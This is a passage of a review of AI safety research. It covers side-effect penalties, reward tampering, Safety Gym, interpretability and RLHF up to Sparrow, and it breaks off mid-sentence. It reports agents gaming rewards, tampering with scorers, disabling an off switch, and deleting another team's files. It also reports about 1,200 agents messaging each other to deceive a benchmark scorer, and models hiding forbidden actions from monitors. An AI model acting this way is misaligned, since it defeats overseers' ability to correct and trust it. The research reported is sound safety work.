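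The worlds are better evidence of the team's motives. The team chose the problems with very powerful future agents in mind. People at MIRI helped develop the absent-supervisor world, and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested the tomato world. A company interested only in its products would have had little reason to build either.

### Penalties for lost options

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had explained why simple penalties on changing the world go wrong. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of a penalty into two choices and tested them in combination. A designer has to pick a baseline state *s*′ to compare the present state *s* with, and a measure *d* of the difference. The agent then trains on

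*r* − β · *d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task and β sets the size of the penalty. Their own measure, relative reachability, adds up lost options:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

*N* is the number of possible states, and *R*(*s*; *x*) describes how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can reach *x* and 0 if it can't.

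Suppose, for illustration, that the box world has 10 possible states, and the agent can reach all of them as long as it leaves the box alone. After pushing the box to the right, it can reach nine. It can push the box back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so it can't return to the exact starting state. After pushing the box into the corner, it can reach only four. The two distances are 0.1 and 0.6. If β is 10, the penalties are one point and six points, and the two steps saved by the shorter route no longer make up the difference. If β is 1, the penalties are only 0.1 and 0.6, and the agent still pushes the box into the corner.

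An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. Both pushes make that impossible, so both get the maximum penalty and the agent has no reason to choose the milder one. In the experiments, this measure failed in the box world with every baseline, while relative reachability scored nearly perfectly.

When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, agents interfered with other people, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned. In a sushi restaurant world, agents with the relative reachability penalty took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. Comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing avoids this, but it can make the agent undo its own work. In another world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase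 counted as a deviation. Under some versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues recommended a baseline in which the agent skips only its latest action, combined with looking ahead for delayed effects. Relative reachability with this baseline did well in all three worlds. But for each world, the team tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best hidden score, which designers wouldn't have outside a test world. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, an agent that steers but spills coffee on the seats gets no extra penalty for the spill.

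A further test showed that penalizing side effects can conflict with keeping an agent easy to shut down. Some penalties that counted only lost options, compared with doing nothing, led the agent to disable its own off switch. Versions that also penalized gains in options did not, but they would discourage useful changes too.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argued in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that lost options matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Their method therefore gives the agent a bonus for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task.

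A simple bonus would bring back the sushi problem, since an agent could preserve future tasks involving the food by taking it away from the customer. To prevent this, the program imagines a reference agent that has followed a default course, such as doing nothing. In a predictable world, if the agent would need *n* steps to reach a future goal and the reference agent would need *n*′, the goal contributes

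γ^max(*n*, *n*′)

to the bonus, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a goal that both could reach in five steps contributes about 0.95. If the agent has broken the vase, a goal that needs the vase contributes nothing. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, a goal that needs the sushi also contributes nothing, whatever the agent does, so taking the dish gains it nothing.

The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. In the last two worlds, the agent collects coins and can leave boxes stuck along the way. "Network" means a small neural network estimated the bonus.

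| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, reference agent, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes, even though the puzzle was still tiny. The network could handle that puzzle but left about a third of the boxes stuck. The team no longer needed the hidden score to set β, however. They chose the largest value that still let the agent earn full reward on its current task, or at least 90% of it when the network estimated the bonus.

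They also reversed part of their earlier advice. Suppose an agent opens a door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. With the 2018 baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the breakage counts as the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. In the 2020 paper, they instead recommended comparing with a reference agent that had done nothing from the beginning. Under that baseline, some agents had put the rescued vase back on the belt, so neither baseline avoids every problem.

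### Tampering with the feedback

Ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't affect, which makes tampering impossible by assumption. But a future assistant that learns from its user's ratings could also influence the user. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) described a DeepMind platform without such a protected channel. The agent gathers apples in a three-dimensional world that also contains pairs of blocks. Its reward is the distance between the two blocks in a pair along one axis, and it can pick the blocks up and carry them away. A separate record of the true reward shows the researchers what the agent should have received.

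An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator left the blocks alone and gathered apples, though somewhat fewer than the demonstrator did. A third agent learned from advice on the long-term value of each action and tried only to get the best reading at the next step. It gathered apples until it happened to come close to a block, then picked the block up.

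The blocks represent anything that carries feedback, including a person's opinions. But training had directly rewarded the agent that carried the blocks off, so Turner's distinction applies too. Kumar and colleagues wrote that the most alarming scenario on their list, an AI that runs a company and turns on its owners, would require systems very different from those of 2020.

A companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), tested a remedy for tampering. An agent normally gets feedback on the action it has just taken, so if that action corrupts the feedback, the inflated reading reinforces it. The paper's method draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, *a*, and asks the supervisor about the other, *k*. Only the feedback on *k* changes the policy.

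In an invented example, an agent can either gather an apple or move a block. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for gathering an apple and 0 for moving a block, but moving a block adds 10 to whatever reading comes back. In standard training, the readings are 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, so the agent learns to move blocks. Suppose instead that a decoupled agent takes each action half the time. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 50% chance that it is moving a block, which adds 5 to the average reading. The averages are 6 for the apple and 5 for the block, so the apple leads by 1, as it would without tampering.

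In symbols, the reading is δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*, where δ is the true approval and *c* is the corruption. The policy changes in proportion to

(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*) · ∇ log π(*k* | *s*).

The average of ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) over the policy's own choices is zero, and *c* does not depend on *k*, so the term with *c* also averages to zero. In the REALab experiments, standard algorithms tampered, while the decoupled ones did not and still performed well on the task. The supervisor in these tests was a program with no information about tampering, so the result did not depend on anyone recognizing tampering.

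The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that tampering shifts the feedback on every possible query by the same amount. An assistant that persuaded its user to approve of one particular thing would violate this assumption, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that their theory doesn't cover many realistic forms of corruption. The supervisor must also know the world well enough to judge the long-term effects of each action, so the method still faces the problem that amplification and debate were meant to solve.

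### Safety Gym and limits on cost

An agent that ends up safe may still have done a lot of damage while learning. In November 2019, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* introduced a set of simulated environments for measuring such damage. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected developers to train more agents directly in the real world, because simulators would struggle to reproduce things such as interactions between people and AI.

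Three kinds of simulated robot, including a four-legged one called Doggo, have to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box without entering hazardous areas or hitting obstacles. The technology site Packt Hub counted 18 main environments and nine more for checking performance on the task separately from safety. The software reports the cost of unsafe events separately from the reward, and the aim is to

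maximize *J*_R(π) subject to *J*_C(π) ≤ *d*,

where *J*_R is the policy's expected total reward, *J*_C its expected total cost and *d* the limit that the designer allows.

This way of posing the problem came from earlier work on safe reinforcement learning, and Ray and colleagues proposed making it the standard. Suppose a delivery robot earns a point for each parcel. If the same score also covers collisions, its designer has to decide how many points to subtract for each one. If the penalty is too small, the robot will hit people to save time, and if it is too large, the robot may never leave the depot. A separate limit on collisions, such as one in 10,000 trips, is easier to state and to check.

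The team ran two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and versions of both that adjust a penalty as they learn. The adjusted versions train on

*J*_R − λ(*J*_C − *d*)

and raise λ while the cost is over the limit. The comparison also included Constrained Policy Optimization, an earlier method of Joshua Achiam's that tries to respect the limit at every update. The ordinary algorithms earned the most reward and ran up the highest costs, because they ignored the cost altogether. Those with the adjustable penalty mostly kept costs near the limit but gave up a good deal of reward. Constrained Policy Optimization had the stronger theory behind it, yet it usually went over the limit, since running it with neural networks requires approximations.

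All of these agents began with no knowledge of the hazards and had to run into some of them to learn. The benchmark therefore also counts costs over all of training, but none of the methods could bring that total to zero. ReQueST was meant to avoid such early accidents by collecting people's ratings of imagined behavior.

Safety Gym is the closest to ordinary engineering of the work described here. Anyone who builds robots has a reason to want it, and researchers in an established field adopted it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists it as a benchmark alongside the gridworlds, and *GUARD* (2023) describes a larger benchmark built partly on its code. Its wider appeal makes it weaker evidence than the tomato world that worry about advanced AI led to experiments nobody else would have run.

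### Toy worlds and real systems

Leike and colleagues described their worlds as "minimal safety checks", anticipating the fair objection that a grid of 100 cells has little to do with an AI that runs a company. An algorithm that misbehaves in a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one, where testing is much harder. They did not claim that an algorithm that passes is safe, since passing tests can't prove that it has no problems. Kumar and colleagues likewise offered REALab as a unit test, a quick check of one software component.

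The reply is sound for the agents of 2017, which had learned only from the grid, but it is less convincing for language models. A model trained on millions of pages about homes and offices may have learned that people dislike broken vases, and still push a box into a corner when the box is only a letter on a grid. Failing the simple test would then be weak evidence of how the model would behave in an office.

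Researchers still use the old gridworlds, with changes that partly address their limitations. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), the prompts leave out the objectives, rewards and safety rules, so that models have to explore and can't just imitate the safe answer to a test they recognize. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) pairs five gridworlds with realistic tasks that pose the same safety problems, such as migrating a database or handling support tickets.

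DeepMind researchers also gathered evidence from systems that were not built to study safety. Victoria Krakovna started a public list of specification gaming cases in 2018, and it had about 60 when DeepMind published a post on the subject in 2020. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, but the arm just flipped the red block upside down. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

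Like the boat race, these cases arose in ordinary practice, and the list has the same gap because people submit striking failures while nobody records the many reward functions that worked. Krakovna and colleagues cited the DeepMind post when they predicted in 2020 that specification gaming would probably get worse as systems became more capable. The prediction rests on the argument that stronger systems find more loopholes, since a collection of anecdotes can't show a trend. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a much larger collection with the same weakness. It contains 3,607 unverified user reports about AI agents, 217 of which an automatic classifier labeled as reward hacking.

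### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, runs many agents on the same ordinary tasks and reports how often each cheats to complete them, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

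Some of this cheating closely resembles the toy worlds. One agent, assigned to free up space in shared file storage, deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using, a workplace version of the vase problem. Others tampered with the program that scored them. Faisal also recounts a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer.

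Some of the strongest models have low cheating rates, which is evidence against the simplest form of the 2020 prediction, that greater ability by itself brings more cheating. The argument behind the prediction could still be right, because the tracker compares models from companies that train them differently and can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of a company's efforts to prevent cheating. Detection is also imperfect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases.

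An agent's surroundings can also greatly change how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% of those that saw one that an AI reviewer had rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

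## Adversarial testing and interpretability

The gridworlds and Safety Gym test for faults their designers had already thought of. A trained network may also have faults that nobody expected and that ordinary tests almost never trigger. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2021) that people don't know whether neural networks "have hidden vulnerabilities that are not apparent from testing". Researchers at the two laboratories looked for such faults through adversarial testing, which searches for inputs that make a system fail, and interpretability, which examines the inside of a network to find out how it reaches its answers.

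### Searching for rare failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind explained why random testing is a poor way to find rare disasters. They gave the example of a self-driving car company that decides one accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its car is safe enough, the company would have to test-drive it for at least 100 million miles.

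The method concentrated tests on dangerous starting conditions. A neural network, *f*(*x*), predicted the probability of failure from each starting condition *x*. In a driving simulator, *x* was the shape of the track, and failure meant hitting a wall. In a second task, *x* was a simulated humanoid's initial pose, and failure meant falling over.

A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide examples for such a network. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The team therefore trained *f* on records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. These records already existed, so using them required no extra episodes.

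To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. Across five humanoid agents, the median search took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The median reduction in episodes was 3,100-fold for the humanoids and 198-fold for driving. The reduction in time was smaller, about 61-fold and 27-fold, because training the risk predictor *f* also takes time.

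Estimating how often an agent fails takes more care, because testing mostly dangerous starts exaggerates the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this with importance sampling, a standard statistical method. If *p*(*x*) is how often a start normally occurs, the program tests it with a probability proportional to *p*(*x*)·√*f*(*x*). After *n* tests, the estimated failure rate is

P̂ = (1/*n*) Σ *C*ₜ · *Z*/√*f*(*x*ₜ).

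Here *C*ₜ is 1 if test *t* ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and *Z* is the average of √*f* over ordinary starts. Taking the square root gives the least noisy estimate when *f* is exactly right.

In an invented example, 99% of tracks are easy, with a crash chance of 1 in 10,000, and 1% are hard, with a crash chance of 1 in 4. *Z* is then 0.0149. The program tests hard tracks about 34% of the time, and a crash occurs roughly once in 12 tests instead of once in 385. Each crash counts as 0.03 of a crash on a hard track and 1.49 on an easy one. On average, the estimate equals the true rate of 0.26%.

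The estimate is right on average even when *f* is inaccurate, provided *f* is never zero where the agent could fail. But if *f* badly underrates some dangerous starting conditions, a short series of tests will often understate the risk. The method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. For driving, the method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000.

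The method depends on weaker agents failing in much the same way as the final one. That is plausible for a humanoid losing its balance, but it would not hold for the danger Cotra described, where only a very capable system behaves badly, because its weaker predecessors would provide no examples of the failure.

Uesato and colleagues used self-driving cars, not advanced AI, to explain why their work mattered. They drew on established research on estimating the probability of rare events and on fooling neural networks. Jonathan Uesato was later first author of the decoupled-approval study, which addressed tampering, but the 2018 paper alone doesn't show that its authors were safety-motivated in the strict sense.

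### Attacks that nobody trained for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to fool a network, often so slightly that people don't notice. The most common defense is to train the network on altered images. By 2019 many researchers were working on such defenses, but mostly tested them against the kind of attack used in training. The standard attack, called L∞, can change every pixel of an image by up to a set amount ε.

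Real attackers can switch methods, as advertisers do when they alter their ads to get past blockers that have learned to recognize earlier versions. Kang, Sun and colleagues therefore created four new attacks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). One adds fog to a picture, one adds snow, one covers it with patterned noise, and one alters its compressed JPEG form. A program adjusts each distortion to push the network toward a wrong answer, so a few well-chosen light snowflakes can mislead it more than heavy random snow.

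The benchmark uses these attacks and two others. For each attack *A*, a network's score is

UAR(*A*) = 100 × Σ Acc(*A*, εₖ) / Σ ATA(*A*, εₖ),

where both sums run over six strengths of distortion. Acc is the network's accuracy under attack, and ATA is the best accuracy the team achieved by training networks against that same attack. A score of 100 therefore means that a network resists the attack about as well as one prepared for it. The table shows some of the results from a revised version of the paper, for networks that sort pictures into 100 classes.

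| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ | Average score against the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising ε from 4 to 16 improved the standard score but made the network more vulnerable to the other attacks. A developer who looked only at the standard score would have chosen the worse network. This pattern resembles overoptimization of a reward model.

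Training against L2 attacks, which limit the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, worked best. Adding L∞ attacks doubled the computation and raised the average score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Networks trained against a particular attack did much better against it, scoring above 80 and often above 90. The six attacks also remain unforeseen only if developers follow Kang and colleagues' request not to train on them.

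Daniel Kang of Stanford and Yi Sun of Columbia did part of this work at OpenAI. Their co-authors were Dan Hendrycks at UC Berkeley, Tom Brown at OpenAI, and Jacob Steinhardt, who belonged to both institutions. Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Brown had worked on the 2017 video-clip experiments, and Open Philanthropy funded three of the five authors. The people and the funding suggest a link to worries about advanced AI, but the paper doesn't state one. They justified the research with ordinary security concerns, and it belonged to a large and active mainstream field.

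### Activation atlases

Testing can show that a network fails without showing why. When a network processes an image, each of its neurons produces a number, called its activation. In feature visualization, a program gradually changes an image until a chosen activation or combination of activations is high. The resulting picture suggests what that part of the network responds to. Researchers in Montreal published an early version of the method in 2009, and Chris Olah helped develop it further at Google Brain before moving to OpenAI. He called it a "long strand of research" in VentureBeat's article *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases*.

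In March 2019, Olah, Shan Carter, who was then at Google, and colleagues published a way to map many activations at once, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019). They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and recorded the activations at one random position in each photograph as a list of up to several hundred numbers. A program arranged these lists on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. It then averaged the lists in each square and used feature visualization to make a picture of the average. On one map, animal heads gave way to fur, then legs, then sand and water.

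The maps also exposed mistakes. When the team compared the activations that favored "grey whale" with those that favored "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The network apparently used the same detector for stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

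The team tested ten patches of this kind for each pair of classes it had explored, using 1,000 photographs. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time, or about half the time when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. Patches designed by an optimizer worked much more reliably, but people invented these ones from what they had learned about the network, so their success shows that some of that understanding was correct. The researchers tested only one network, and some of their comparisons revealed no usable patch.

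OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* justified the work by saying that AI is used in "increasingly sensitive contexts", where people need to find weaknesses and investigate failures. Carter (2019), in an announcement for Google, mentioned photo tagging and autonomous driving. The paper also suggested that artists might use an atlas as a palette. These reasons apply to present-day AI at least as well as to advanced AI.

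### A circuit that recognizes dog heads

An atlas shows what a network represents, but not how the network computes it. In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons using the weights of their connections. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), whose six authors all worked at OpenAI, presented the resulting research program, Circuits.

In InceptionV1, a neuron multiplies the activations of neurons in the previous layer by its weights and adds up the results. If the total is negative, the neuron outputs zero. One neuron can therefore excite another through a positive weight or inhibit it through a negative one. A circuit is a group of neurons and the weights that connect them.

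One circuit in InceptionV1 recognizes dogs' heads across four layers:

1. Some neurons respond to features of dogs' heads that face left, and a mirror-image group responds to those that face right.
2. Later neurons in each group combine these features into larger ones. A neuron for a head with a neck, for example, responds only when the head is on the correct side.
3. At each stage the two groups inhibit each other through negative weights, which sharpens the difference between left and right.
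4. The last neurons receive positive input from both groups, so they respond to a head facing either way.

The weights indicate that the network recognizes dogs by tracking how fur, eyes and snouts fit together, as well as whether they are present. The explanation is incomplete, because some of the parts also influence the final neurons more directly, and the team had not yet tested it by editing the weights.

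The evidence was stronger for neurons that detect curves. When the researchers rotated an image that activated one of these neurons, that neuron's activity faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They could also set weights by hand to imitate the mechanism they had found. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) showed that neurons in such a hand-built network responded to curves of many sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the learned ones. This match would have been unlikely if their explanation of the mechanism had been badly wrong.

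Other neurons were much harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them may represent 25 different relationships. The team also found a neuron that detected only cars, but the next layer spread its signal across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and thought it let the network store more features than it had neurons. Superposition is a serious obstacle to finding hidden faults, because looking at neurons one by one could miss a feature spread across many of them.

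*Zoom In* compared Circuits to the early use of microscopes and presented it as natural science, without giving risk from advanced AI as a reason for the work. It borrowed several tests from neuroscience and acknowledged that others had already proposed some of its main claims. Its unusual contribution was to spend thousands of hours on individual neurons and trace how they were connected. Safety researchers noticed it quickly. Evan Hubinger, in a post also titled *Zoom In*, recommended the essay to people working on alignment because it made specific claims that others could test. Olah had written in 2016 that safety problems would matter more in future systems, which is some evidence of his motives but not of his co-authors'.

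### Editing a game-playing agent

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied similar methods to reinforcement learning. Their agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character must avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The game generates each level at random, so the agent can't memorize a route. After about two billion steps of training, the agent failed roughly one level in 200.

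One of the network's outputs estimated the agent's chance of finishing the level. The researchers built a display showing which on-screen objects raised or lowered this estimate. In one frame, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw. Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect play.

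These examples could have been misleading, so the team tested its understanding by editing the network. It identified the combination of activations, *v*, that seemed to represent buzzsaws and removed it before the next layer could use it. In symbols, the edit multiplied the activations by

*P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ/‖*v*‖²,

where *I* leaves everything unchanged and the second term removes the part that points along *v*. As a simple example, if the activations are (3, 5, 2) and only the second number represents buzzsaws, the next layer receives (3, 0, 2). The table shows how often each agent failed, and what it ran into, over 10,000 levels.

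| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made buzzsaw collisions about 34 times as common without measurably harming the agent's other abilities. Predicting a specific failure and then causing it provides much better evidence than a plausible picture. But the edited agent still did far better than the original agent did with invisible buzzsaws, and repeating the edit could not make it more than about 50% blind to buzzsaws without causing other damage. The network evidently had ways to detect buzzsaws that the display had not revealed. A developer who tried to remove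 a dangerous ability this way might leave much of it intact.

The team also found that features were easier to interpret when the agent had trained on more levels. Two researchers on average judged 20% of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. The judgments were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen. Hilton and colleagues called the link between varied training and interpretability "highly unproven".

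This project came closer than the others described here to stating a concern with advanced AI. Hilton and colleagues expected "highly capable and influential AI systems" to use large neural networks, and wanted people to be able to understand such networks thoroughly. They asked for methods that would work on larger networks and explain every essential feature. They also warned against training systems to produce explanations that people approve of, because these might sound good but be wrong. But they did not describe a catastrophe, and other researchers were also studying game-playing agents. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2019), for example, offered tools for visualizing and comparing such agents.

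### Interpretability in 2026

Olah later co-founded Anthropic, whose interpretability team spent years trying to explain language models in full by breaking them into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team had shifted its focus over the past year to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

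Anthropic made this change partly because everyday safety work now needs interpretability. Developers can often catch bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

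Current tools often translate a model's internal activity into words without explaining every connection. One, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Lindsey writes that the decline in written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

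## Use of the methods in language-model products after 2020

Part of the training of today's commercial language models grew out of OpenAI's summarization project. Christiano later recalled that the method seemed ready for production by the end of that project, and some of his team began to apply it there. Ryan Lowe, who had worked on the summaries, came to lead this effort, which became a separate team. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory. Jan Leike, who joined from DeepMind that year, took over the alignment team.

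### InstructGPT

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which is different from doing what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story ideas. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a set of models that wrote the story when given the same request. Four of the nine people who wrote the summarization paper worked on InstructGPT, as did Leike.

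The training had the same three steps as the summarization work, applied to whatever customers asked for.

| Step | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 123,169 Reddit posts with their authors' own summaries | About 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors |
| Reward model | 64,832 comparisons between two summaries | Rankings of four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts |
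| Reinforcement learning | Reward model's score minus a KL penalty | The same, on about 31,000 prompts, with ordinary text mixed in |

A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The reward model learned from each pair with the 2017 formula. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted after one pass through the data because the same answer appeared in several pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once.

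The ordinary text in the last step was new. Reinforcement learning had made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained the policy on

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*)] + γ log π(*z*).

The first two terms are the same as in the GPT-2 project, except that ρ is now the model from the imitation step. In the third term, *z* is a passage of the kind used to pretrain GPT-3, and γ sets how much the policy is rewarded for still predicting it well. Adding this term removed most of the damage, while increasing the KL penalty did not.

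About 40 contractors supplied the judgments. They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed. The imitation and reinforcement learning for this model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

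The larger model in Ouyang and colleagues' comparison was plain GPT-3, although *What just happened* describes it as one that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The result therefore can't separate the effect of the written demonstrations from that of the reward model. In 2020, a critic objected that the people who judged the summaries had also trained the model. The evidence for InstructGPT is better on this point, because contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

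### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

A second OpenAI project, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), trained GPT-3 to search, follow links and quote passages in a text-only browser, then write an answer citing those passages. Barnes and Christiano had suggested the project. Its leaders included John Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Jacob Hilton, who had studied the CoinRun agent.

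The citations were mainly meant to help the raters, because checking whether a quoted passage supports a claim is much easier than finding out whether the claim is true. The model first learned from about 6,000 examples of people using the browser, and a reward model then learned from about 16,000 comparisons, following the 2020 method. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time.

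Most of the gain again came from the reward model. Using it to pick the best of 64 answers beat plain imitation in 68% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning alone beat imitation in 58%, and combining the two methods added little.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, it said it had trained the model using "the same methods as InstructGPT", with small differences in data collection. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies to train the reward model (OpenAI, 2022). Schulman, Hilton, Ouyang, Lowe and Leike are all named in the acknowledgments. According to a secondhand account from Ngo, a researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo also understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

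How much the reinforcement learning contributed is less certain. In the same week OpenAI released a model called text-davinci-003. According to the data company Scale, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, the new model used RLHF, while its predecessor had only imitated human demonstrations and highly scored samples of model output. Christiano thought the difference in quality between them was modest, and that a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. But even the older model depended on scoring to select the good samples.

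### Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant

Geoffrey Irving took the method to DeepMind. He was the last author, usually the senior one, of the paper on Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions with evidence from Google Search. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built Sparrow from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and wrote 23 rules for it, such as a ban on threatening statements. In one task, raters chose the best of several replies. In another, they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and reported whether it had. The researchers trained separate reward models to predict the raters' preferences and the rule violations.

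To choose among eight candidate replies, the program gave each the score

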